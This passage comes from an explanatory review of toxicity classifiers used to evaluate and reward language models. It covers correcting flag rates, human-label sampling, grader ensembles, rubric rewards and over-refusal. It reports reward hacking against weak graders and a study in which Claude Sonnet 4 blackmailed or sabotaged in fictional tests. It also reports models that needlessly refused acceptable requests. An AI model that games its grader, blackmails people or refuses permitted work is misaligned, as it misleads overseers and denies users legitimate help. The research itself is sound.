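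Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets so that others can still study its behavior. The archive can't score a new model's output, and they recommend using it only for historical comparisons. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, either alone or with calibrated classifiers whose weights are public. Anyone who uses an LLM judge should publish its settings and system prompt.

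The paper also lists ten requirements for a successor, half of them technical and half about governance. For example, it should have fixed versions, state what it measures and where that definition stops applying, and take the conversation into account. Its score should reflect how much people agree. Developers should test it separately in each language, since Perspective gave a Hindi insult a score of 0.10 and the English equivalent 0.97. It should also be independent of the systems it evaluates and have more than one funder. According to the paper, no available classifier has both fixed versions and a clearly stated scope. Guard models let users supply their own definition of harm, but whoever writes the policy then decides what counts as toxic, and people rarely track versions of these policies.

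The paper takes a position and doesn't build or test a successor to Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues say they haven't estimated the cost, and that the requirements mostly reflect researchers' priorities. They add that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, so closed competitors may be worse. Their proposals would solve the problem of classifiers changing without notice, but not the problem that training can raise the miss rate.

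### What system cards report

AI companies publish system cards, reports on a model's abilities and risks, when they release their models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results from a test for hate, a category that now includes harassment. The test uses difficult conversations taken from real use, built around cases in which existing models had replied badly. The score is the share of replies that don't break OpenAI's policy. GPT-5.1 scored 0.808, GPT-5.4 0.943 and GPT-5.5 1.000. Of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol scored 0.982 and the other two 1.000. An automatic grader produces this kind of score, according to OpenAI's *Evaluations hub*.

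OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It also tells readers not to compare scores from different cards, because its policies, graders and data change. It retested the older models for this card, which avoids the mistake Perspective's users made when they compared scores from different years. But OpenAI doesn't give the grader's recall or false positive rate with the results, so a score of 1.000 means only that the grader found no violations.

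OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses much the same test under the name "safe completion rate". It says an earlier, easier set had become relatively saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the set to measure progress. In a separate test with images, Astra did slightly worse on hate than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Anthropic reports the share of harmless responses to harmful requests in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and says it remained high. The older *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives this share as 98.76% (± 0.29%) for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% (± 0.43%) for its predecessor. Margins like these normally reflect the number of prompts, not the grader's mistakes. The overall rate also combines many kinds of harmful request, so a reader can't extract a figure for hate.

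These tests show whether a model handles a bad request safely, but they are less suited to finding unrequested contempt, such as the remarks about caste in the hiring conversations that Dammu and colleagues collected.

The GPT-5.6 card also includes a test that comes closer to measuring prevalence. OpenAI randomly sampled past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and used an automated grader to label the replies. It estimates that the grader would find harassment in about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies. Because the conversations are approximately representative, this figure is better evidence about ordinary use than a score on difficult prompts.

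OpenAI cautions that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 12,000, it would produce about 8.3 false flags per 100,000 replies, almost all of the 8.6 total. If instead every flag was correct but the grader caught only a tenth of the violations, the true rate would be 86 per 100,000. OpenAI compares simulated rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol so that errors in its method affect both, but these errors cancel only if the grader judges both models equally well.

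### Correcting a flag rate

If a classifier's error rates are known, anyone can correct for them. The flags are a mixture of correct ones and false positives, so if f is the false positive rate,

flag rate = recall × prevalence + f × (1 − prevalence),

and solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate − f) / (recall − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate a disease's prevalence from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the form above. Comparing the classifier's labels with human labels on a set of outputs provides estimates of its error rates, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes.

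Here is a hypothetical model before and after detoxification, with f at 2% throughout.

| Measurement | Flag rate | Recall | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 7% | 65% | 7.9% |
| After training, if recall is unchanged | 2.3% | 65% | 0.5% |
| After training, if recall has dropped | 2.3% | 10% | 3.75% |

A developer who assumed recall hadn't changed would report that toxicity fell by 94%. If recall had dropped to 10%, the actual fall would be 53%. The flag rate is the same in both cases, so classifying more outputs wouldn't show which figure is right. Since miss rates can rise during detoxification, as they did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, developers need to remeasure the classifier's error rates after every training run.

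The false positive rate, f, needs to be measured with the same care. After training, with recall at 10%, an f of 1.5% instead of 2% would raise the corrected prevalence from 3.75% to 9.4%, and an f of 2.3% would lower it to zero. Estimating an f of about 2% to within half a percentage point takes around 3,000 labelled harmless texts. The correction also magnifies chance variation in the flag rate, because it divides by recall minus f. This divisor is 0.63 before training and 0.08 afterwards, so the same random error in the flag rate shifts the corrected prevalence about eight times as much after training.

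Perspective flagged 1.5% of DExperts' outputs on ToxiGen prompts. In the 2025 audit, Perspective had a recall of 24.6% on ToxiGen's statements and a false positive rate of 1.2%. Correcting the flag rate with these figures gives a prevalence of 1.3%. If there were no false positives, it would be 6.1%. Both estimates assume that Perspective detects toxic text from GPT-2 as well as it detects ToxiGen's statements, which nobody has checked.

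If the flag rate is lower than the estimate of f, the formula gives a negative prevalence. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product and film recommendations. For one catalogue, three of four corrected rates fell below zero because specificity (one minus the false positive rate) was estimated from three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to study overlap between reviews of scientific papers, sets negative results to zero. This is sensible, but a reader could easily mistake such a zero for evidence that the behaviour never occurs.

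A classifier that flags nothing causes a worse problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found this with an LLM judge meant to detect errors by AI agents handling transactions, and concluded that a near-zero flag rate is uninformative about the true rate. That is true when recall is unknown. But if other evidence showed that recall was at least 10%, no flags among 10,000 outputs would make a prevalence above about 0.3% unlikely. So a near-zero flag rate can be strong evidence of low toxicity, but only if recall was recently measured on the same model's output.

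### Reading the outputs that a classifier passed

To measure recall on a newly trained model, people have to find toxic texts that the classifier missed. The only unbiased way to do this is to read a random sample of the outputs with low scores. First, the developer collects new outputs on prompts like those that users send. The classifier then divides them into flagged and passed texts, and people label a random sample of each. The raters should see the prompt, since it may reveal the target of a remark. They should not see the classifier's verdict, which might influence them, a weakness that *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports in its own labelling. The prevalence is then

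(share flagged × toxic share of flagged texts) + (share passed × toxic share of passed texts).

This calculation doesn't require any earlier error rates.

Suppose the developer in the example collects 10,000 outputs after training. The classifier flags 230 and passes 9,770. If recall has dropped to 10%, about 338 of the passed outputs are toxic, and a random sample of 300 would contain about ten of them. If recall is still 65%, only about 17 are toxic, and the sample would probably contain none or one. Labeling 300 passed outputs is therefore enough to detect a drop this large, even though the classifier flags 230 outputs in both cases.

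Finding ten toxic texts in a sample of 300 passed outputs is not enough to measure the new recall precisely, because the toxic share of all passed outputs could be from about 1.6% to 6%. If people also label all 230 flagged texts and find 37 toxic, the developer can conclude that prevalence is between about 2% and 6% and recall between about 6% and 19%.

If the raters find no toxic text at all, the sample still leaves some possible. When the toxic share of passed outputs is m, the probability that a random sample of 300 contains none is

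(1 − m)^300,

which is 5% when m is about 1%. A clean sample of 300 therefore gives an upper bound of about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Among 9,770 passed outputs, this would still allow nearly 100 toxic ones. For a clean sample of n texts the bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 labels.

The bound applies to the output as a whole and can be much weaker for the few texts that mention a particular group. If 5% of outputs mention Muslims, a sample of 300 includes about 15 such texts. Finding nothing toxic among those 15 rules out only a toxic share above 18%. A developer studying one group should sample more of the texts that mention it, then give them less weight in the overall estimate.

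The bound also assumes that raters recognise implicit toxicity, which hurried readers often miss. If the raters noticed only 70% of the toxic texts, finding none in a sample of 300 would give a bound of about 1.4% instead of 1%.

### Combining many scores with few labels

Human labels are expensive and classifier scores are cheap. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. People label a random sample of the model's outputs, and the classifier scores both this sample and a much larger set. The estimate is

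toxic share in the labelled sample + λ × (flag rate in the large set − flag rate in the labelled sample).

Suppose that people label 500 outputs and find 20 toxic, or 4%. The classifier flags 2.8% of them but only 2.3% of the large set, so the labelled sample probably contains slightly too many toxic texts. With λ at 1, the estimate falls from 4% to 3.5%.

The number λ sets how much weight the classifier gets. In a later version of the method, PPI++, the data determine the value that makes the estimate most precise. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives it as approximately

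prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (recall − f) / [flag rate × (1 − flag rate)].

In the detoxification example, this value is 0.71 before training. If recall has dropped to 10% after training, the value is 0.13, and the estimate of 4% would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The method relies on the classifier when it is good and on the human labels otherwise.

When the large set is big enough, the best λ reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between flags and human labels. In the same figures, this correlation is 0.67 before training and 0.10 afterwards, so the classifier replaces about 45% of the human labels before training but only 1% afterwards, when the developer most needs to know what it misses. Using the classifier's scores instead of its flags might save more labels, since even scores below the threshold carried some information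 about implicit hate in the 2025 audit.

Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, prediction-powered inference does not require a known recall. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the labels are correct and the labelled outputs are a random sample from the model under test. Developers may be tempted to save money by reusing labels from an earlier model. Fiedler shows that this removes the advantage. To be unbiased with another model's labels, the method must set λ to 1/(recall − f), and must assume that these error rates are the same for both models. It then becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction. With the labels from before training, the example gives

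7.9% + (2.3% − 7%) / 0.63 = 0.5%,

the same wrong answer as before if recall has really dropped to 10%.

Fiedler also tested these methods on real data, using LLM judges to mark two models' answers to exam questions. Since the correct answers were known, he could check every estimate. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The table gives the estimates of this lead with two judges.

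| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead (percentage points) | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 as judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++ with labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |

Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers than Qwen 2.5's. Correcting with the same error rates for both models was therefore even more misleading than not correcting at all, and the confidence intervals excluded the true difference by a wide margin. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead about threefold. The test didn't involve toxicity, but the same problem could arise when comparing a model before and after detoxification, because the classifier may well be worse at judging one version than the other.

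Fiedler recommends publishing recall minus f for each model and the difference between these two values, with confidence intervals. The difference must be close to zero for the models to share error rates, but even then sharing them may not be safe. If the judge is poor or its quality differs between models, researchers should make a weaker claim instead of choosing the method that gives the most favourable result.

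## Using toxicity scores as rewards: remedies that have been tested

Once people have found toxic texts that a classifier missed, a developer can train the classifier on them. Wen and colleagues tried this with 4,000 human-labelled toxic replies, half from GPT-3.5-turbo and half from the LLaMA-13B model that the researchers had trained to favour indirect hostility. They fine-tuned a small RoBERTa model on these replies and the BAD conversations. The table gives recall in per cent.

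| Classifier | BAD conversations | GPT-3.5-turbo replies | LLaMA-13B replies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ToxiGen classifier | 44.72 | 24.86 | 17.49 |
| BAD classifier | 75.15 | 35.91 | 9.84 |
| Davinci003 | 70.62 | 41.53 | 37.16 |
| New classifier | 78.16 | 82.32 | 78.69 |
| New classifier, trained without LLaMA-13B replies | 76.31 | 80.11 | 71.58 |

The older classifiers did worst on the LLaMA-13B replies, catching between 10% and 37% of them. The new classifier caught 79%. It also did slightly better than the old BAD classifier on the BAD conversations.

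The training and test texts came from the same two models, which makes this test easier than real use. The version trained without LLaMA-13B's replies still caught 72% of them, but this is only a partial check. LLaMA-13B had first learned to write such replies by imitating GPT-3.5-turbo, so the two models probably resemble each other more than either resembles an unrelated chatbot.

The paper also gives no false positive rate, which is a more serious gap. It describes all 4,000 new examples as toxic. If they all were, the only harmless examples came from BAD, where older chatbots wrote the replies, and the classifier may have learned to flag the style of newer chatbots. Wen and colleagues had about 130 GPT-3.5-turbo replies that raters had judged harmless, enough for a rough check.

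They also didn't train a language model against the new classifier, so its value as a reward is unknown, though in theory it could be large. In the earlier worked example with a KL penalty, the classifier couldn't detect implicit toxicity at all, and training reduced total toxicity from 10% to 4.3%. If the new classifier gives 79% of implicitly toxic texts the same high score as explicit ones, and still makes no mistakes on harmless texts, total toxicity falls to 1.1%. If another part of the reward also favours hostility, total toxicity falls to 4.6%, whereas it rose to 16.9% with the earlier classifier. In both cases, the new classifier can't detect about 87% of the remaining toxic text, so the flag rate would still understate the model's toxicity.

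Kang and colleagues found a much smaller gain from retraining. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on indirect toxic texts from their own red-team model and harmless posts from public collections. On five public Chinese test sets, its average accuracy was 91.97%, compared with 90.83% for the same model trained on a mixture of the five collections. The whole gain came from SCCD, a cyberbullying collection, where accuracy rose from 84.93% to 93.73%. On the other four, accuracy fell by an average of 0.8 points.

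Two-thirds of the texts in each test set were toxic, so a classifier that flagged everything would be 67% accurate. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the new classifier missed fewer toxic texts or raised fewer false alarms. The test texts were also public posts, not the indirect texts that the detectors had so often missed, so the results might not show a benefit specific to insinuation. They are weak evidence for retraining, but not strong evidence against it.

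Researchers have also retrained reward models on their own failures. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to find outputs that a reward model overrated, and added them to its training data. The retrained models were harder to exploit. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that language models trained with reward models retrained this way drifted less from their starting point, and that an LLM judge preferred their output. Less drift is generally a good sign, but it is weak evidence about implicit toxicity, because a model can stay close to its starting point and still produce the politely worded stereotypes it began with.

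### Combining several classifiers

A developer could instead use several classifiers in the reward, hoping that each catches what the others miss. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this with reward models for summaries and helpful replies. They pretrained five versions of a base model, differing only in random seed, and fine-tuned each version five times, giving 25 reward models per task. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models from different base versions scored the same 16 outputs, their top-scoring outputs differed more than half the time.

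Combining five reward models worked better than using one, and worked best when the five came from different base versions. The groups still failed when every member made the same mistake. For example, language models trained to write factual summaries made the summaries too short, and those trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats.

A little algebra shows why. Write classifier i's score for a text y as

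sᵢ(y) = t(y) + c(y) + eᵢ(y),

where t is the true toxicity, c is an error that all the classifiers share, and eᵢ is the classifier's own error. Averaging n classifiers shrinks their own errors, whose variance falls by a factor of n if they are independent, but leaves c unchanged. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that disagreement between judges reveals nothing about c. A developer who sends only disputed texts to human readers would therefore never find the insults that every classifier misses.

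The shared error matters only if it differs between replies to the same prompt. If all the classifiers underrate the toxicity of every reply to a long message by the same amount, the ranking of those replies doesn't change. If they underrate the toxicity of polite replies more than that of rude ones, training can exploit the difference.

For implicit toxicity, the shared error is probably large, because many classifiers learned from ratings by people who overlooked the same insinuations. Suppose the reward penalizes a reply if any of the five classifiers that Wen and colleagues tested flags it. A rough estimate from their miss rates on GPT-3.5-turbo's toxic replies is that all five would miss about 26% of those replies if their misses were independent. If they tended to miss the same replies, the figure could be as high as 58%, the miss rate of the best classifier alone. The five together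 could also wrongly flag up to 10% of harmless texts if each wrongly flagged 2%.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested a group of evaluators on school mathematics problems, where the correct answers are known. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but in both cases it kept rising late in training while accuracy fell. The model had apparently found wrong answers that the whole group rated highly.

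### Written rules and rubrics

Raters and classifiers miss insinuations partly because they were not instructed or trained to detect them. A developer can list what counts as harm and have a language model grade each reply against the list. In tests by Fan and colleagues, such rules made GPT-4o better at detecting bias.

OpenAI turned this kind of grading into a reward. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a safety policy into simple statements about a reply, such as whether it refuses the request or criticises the user. A grader model estimates the probability φᵢ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

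reward model's score + Σ wᵢφᵢ.

The researchers chose the weights wᵢ so that the total ranks example replies in the order the policy requires. They needed only 518 hand-labelled replies, which they used to refine the grader's instructions. The largest grader model judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest judged 43.8% correctly.

For hate speech, the policy mainly covered requests to write it, and a rule about refusing those requests doesn't cover a condescending remark in an ordinary reply. A developer could add a statement such as "the reply implies that a group is less capable", but Mu and colleagues did not test one. They say the method suits behaviour that is easy to judge, and warn that a grader can pass its own biases on to the model it trains.

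*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model exploits such a grader. The researchers trained models on medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of criteria. They used a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the grader had newly accepted as met and counted how many a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

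| Grader used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, most of the late gains were false. The strong grader reduced the problem but did not remove it. Both graders made similar kinds of error, and about a third came from treating something unstated as if the reply had stated it. A grader that looks for insinuation has to infer unstated meaning all the time, so it might find insinuations that aren't there.

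A better grader also couldn't compensate for an incomplete list of criteria. Even after training with the strong grader, judges who followed the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Similarly, training on a toxicity rubric that lists slurs, threats and insults would not discourage stereotypes, however capable the grader. The medical and science criteria all rewarded answers for including something, whereas most toxicity criteria would have to penalize answers for what they include, so the error rates may not apply to toxicity.

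The form of the score also matters. Jev, the safety judge in Lee and colleagues' experiments, gave better results when the reward was a probability than when it was a yes-or-no answer. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) combines a written policy with a graded score, so developers can change the policy without retraining the reward model. The reward model learns to separate borderline violations from severe ones, which should help with texts that are only mildly demeaning. The paper reports safer models without excessive refusals, but safety is a much broader target than implicit toxicity.

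### Graders that reason about implied meaning

Other researchers train the grader to work out what a text implies before classifying it. *ToxiFrench* bases this reasoning on a list of rhetorical strategies. Some, such as coded language and condescending remarks that seem neutral, point to hidden hostility, while others, such as quoting a hateful claim to reject it, are reasons not to flag a text. A grader trained only on the hostile strategies would probably flag more counter-speech.

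*SMARTER* (2025) trains detectors to write an explanation with each label, using a small number of labelled examples and explanations that language models generate themselves. Its examples show that the explanations can be unreliable. For one post that combined a coded slur with an attack on diversity, some versions of the detector generated explanations saying that the language disparaged people of colour, while others labelled the post harmless, with explanations saying that it contained no negative language about any group.

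Longer reasoning doesn't reliably produce more balanced verdicts either. In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested three language models on implicit hate datasets, using five styles of prompt. Asking for an explanation gave Llama 2 its best balance between missing hate and flagging harmless text, but Mixtral flagged far too much on the Latent Hatred dataset with every style. These models are old, and newer ones may reason better about allusions.

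The same study raises a problem with using a grader's confidence as a reward. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability that a model was more confident in a correct label than in an incorrect one, where 50% is chance. It was 89% to 96% on ToxiGen but only 64% to 67% on Latent Hatred. Confidence was less informative on the harder texts, where it would matter most for a graded reward.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) uses a reasoning judge to train another model. The judge, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, learned through reinforcement learning to write an analysis before rating safety and quality. It earned a reward of 1 if its label matched the one in the synthetic data and 0 if it didn't. If that data labeled a backhanded compliment as safe, the judge would be rewarded for reasoning its way to that answer.

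### Updating the grader during training

A fixed classifier gets further out of date as the language model changes. One remedy is to train an attacker alongside the model, so that the model keeps training on new attacks. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model plays both roles, rewriting requests to get past its own safeguards and then trying to answer them safely. This uncovered 17.8% more diverse attacks than training an attacker against a fixed defender.

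The paper also proves that when neither side can improve any further, the defender answers every attack safely, "as judged by a reward model". The attacker and defender adapt to each other, but the reward model stays the same. If it can't detect polite contempt, a defender could answer every message with polite contempt and still satisfy the guarantee.

*CHILLGuard* (2026) updates the classifier instead. A generator rewrites labelled examples to make them harder to classify, and the classifier trains on the results over three rounds. The developers grade each new example's difficulty using its true label, the classifier's prediction and a quality score. This should help with a Chinese guard model's known weaknesses, as long as the labels are right. But rewriting can change an insinuation's meaning, as it seems to have done for many of the veiled posts in *SoftHateBench*. A classifier trained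 on such posts would learn to flag harmless text.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, keep the reward model unchanged and add a second model, the auditor. First, another model searches for outputs that exploit the reward model, while the auditor learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal representations. In later training, the auditor lowers the reward for suspicious outputs. An auditor trained on one kind of exploit also helped against others.

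This approach could suit implicit toxicity, since *HatePrototypes* suggests that guard models represent more about implicit hate than is evident from their verdicts. But the study's exploits included gaming code tests and flattering users, and nobody has shown that an auditor would recognise contempt in a courteous reply.

### Training without a toxicity reward

Coalson and colleagues' method, IF-Guide, needs no toxicity reward. It lowered the scores for both explicit and implicit toxicity but worsened general language ability. For the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 18.7 to 22.2, and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.9% to 46.4%. Applying the method to models that had already finished pretraining harmed language ability much less, but the implicit toxicity scores come from the models trained from scratch.

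Another option is to teach a model why some behaviour is wrong. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic with a different problem in *Teaching Claude Why*. In 22% of tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to reach its goals.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate of bad behaviour fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data. However, training on scenarios like those in the test did not improve results on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer overall.

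A quite different dataset worked better. It contained conversations in which users faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this matched the result of 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios on the original test, and gave the best overall result on the audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

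Using a toxicity score as the reward in training is like training on the test, particularly if the developer then reports the same score. The study gives some reason to think that a model would learn more from discussing why a remark is demeaning than from losing reward whenever a classifier flags one. Sun and colleagues' work on racial bias also suggests this, since fine-tuning on their answers, some of which discussed discrimination, reduced bias.

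But this is an argument by analogy, because Kutasov and colleagues did not measure toxic text. A model can explain what is wrong with a stereotype and still use it in a story. Most of their experiments used supervised fine-tuning on two sizes of Claude model, and they say their methods don't replace well-designed rewards. To test whether the idea works for toxicity, researchers could train one model on such discussions and another against a classifier, then have people compare the implicit toxicity of the two models' ordinary replies.

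### The cost of a more sensitive grader

Most of these remedies are meant to make a grader detect more toxicity, but they may also make it flag more harmless text, especially about minorities. ElSherief and colleagues found that their implicit-hate classifiers over-flagged tweets containing words like "Jew" and "Black", because those words are common in hateful text.

Language models have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news headline about vandals who targeted the home of Black women, which describes an attack without endorsing it. They compared recall with precision, or how often a flag is correct. Since

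recall / precision = texts flagged / texts that are hateful,

a classifier with higher recall than precision flags too many texts. On Latent Hatred, Mixtral's recall exceeded its precision by 20 to 50 percentage points, depending on the prompt. At a recall of 90% and a precision of 60%, for instance, a classifier flags one and a half times as many texts as it should.

The imbalance largely disappeared on ToxiGen. Zhang and colleagues explain that ToxiGen's harmless texts rarely mention both a sensitive group and a sensitive topic. A developer who checked a new grader only on ToxiGen could therefore miss a problem with false positives.

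Even a modest increase in false positives can outweigh a large gain in recall. Suppose that 20 of a model's 1,000 outputs are toxic, and that a new grader raises recall from 40% to 80% but also raises the false positive rate from 2% to 5%. It catches 8 more toxic texts and wrongly flags 29 more harmless ones. If all 29 were among 50 outputs that mention a minority group, more than half of those outputs would lose reward despite being harmless.

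In *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Kim and Lee (2025) try to reduce both kinds of error by showing the grader labelled examples that resemble the text or concern the same group. The grader can then compare harmless mentions of the group with hateful ones. This seems a sensible precaution when the grader's score is used as a reward, though it requires good examples for every group.

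Needless refusals are the other main drawback. Mu and colleagues had people check how three versions of a model responded to 283 requests it should answer and 70 it should refuse. The table gives each version's share of replies without disallowed content and the share of acceptable requests it did not refuse.

| Training | No disallowed content | No needless refusal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
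| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training with human safety ratings removed all the disallowed content but made the model refuse about one acceptable request in seven. Using the rules instead made the model slightly less safe but led to far fewer refusals. In an earlier attempt with human ratings, the model refused every acceptable request in the test. Mu and colleagues traced this to the comparison data, which contained too few examples of raters marking down a needless refusal. Safety ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's data, so a small imbalance was enough to cause the problem.

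In a separate experiment on grader size, larger graders led to fewer needless refusals at about the same level of safety. So a better grader can reduce errors overall as well as shift the balance between the two kinds.

Developers now often use a separate reward to discourage refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scores replies to harmless prompts by averaging the scores from a helpfulness model and an LLM judge that checks for refusals. *DACE* (2026) gives its safety judge different instructions for harmless prompts, so that refusing them doesn't earn a safety reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping safety and helpfulness separate as objectives, because otherwise a model can satisfy safety criteria with boilerplate and harsh replies.

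Penalizing a model for refusing can also create problems. This may have been one reason missed harm rose in two of the experiments by Lee and colleagues. If a user asks for a joke about immigrants, a model penalized for both refusing and open abuse has an incentive to write something that only hints at the abuse.

Refusal rates also don't capture every loss. A model might answer every question about Islam but become vague, avoid mentioning Muslims by name, or add warnings it wouldn't add to answers about Christians. To detect this, developers would need to compare its replies about different groups as well as count its refusals.

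### Held-out classifiers and human checks

A held-out classifier, which developers use to evaluate the model but never to train or filter it, can show that a reward has stopped working. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the weak grader's scores were highest at or near the end of training, but the panel's scores peaked around the middle. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader had lost a quarter of its gain by the end. A developer who looked only at the training reward would have had no reason to stop early.

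The researchers also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They have the model answer with the criteria in its prompt, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the criteria. The two probabilities get closer as the model absorbs the criteria. In all four runs, the measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores. But it only shows whether the model has absorbed the criteria it was given, so it would miss a kind of contempt that the criteria omit.

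A held-out classifier is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the one used as the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their models with a larger reward model trained on the same data, but suspected that it would share some of the smaller models' errors, so they also used a language model that had not been trained on that data. For toxicity, a guard model and a comment classifier may seem independent, yet both may rate a backhanded compliment as harmless.

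A held-out classifier also becomes less independent if developers use it to choose between training runs. Picking the lowest-scoring of twenty runs is a mild form of optimization, and it favours runs whose toxicity the classifier misses. A classifier that wasn't used to choose the run, or a fresh set of human labels, gives a fairer estimate of the final model's toxicity.

Lee and colleagues recommend checking a judge before and during training, and again whenever the judge changes. The human labels from these checks, including those for outputs that every classifier passed, can help retrain the classifier, as long as the developer holds some back to test it.
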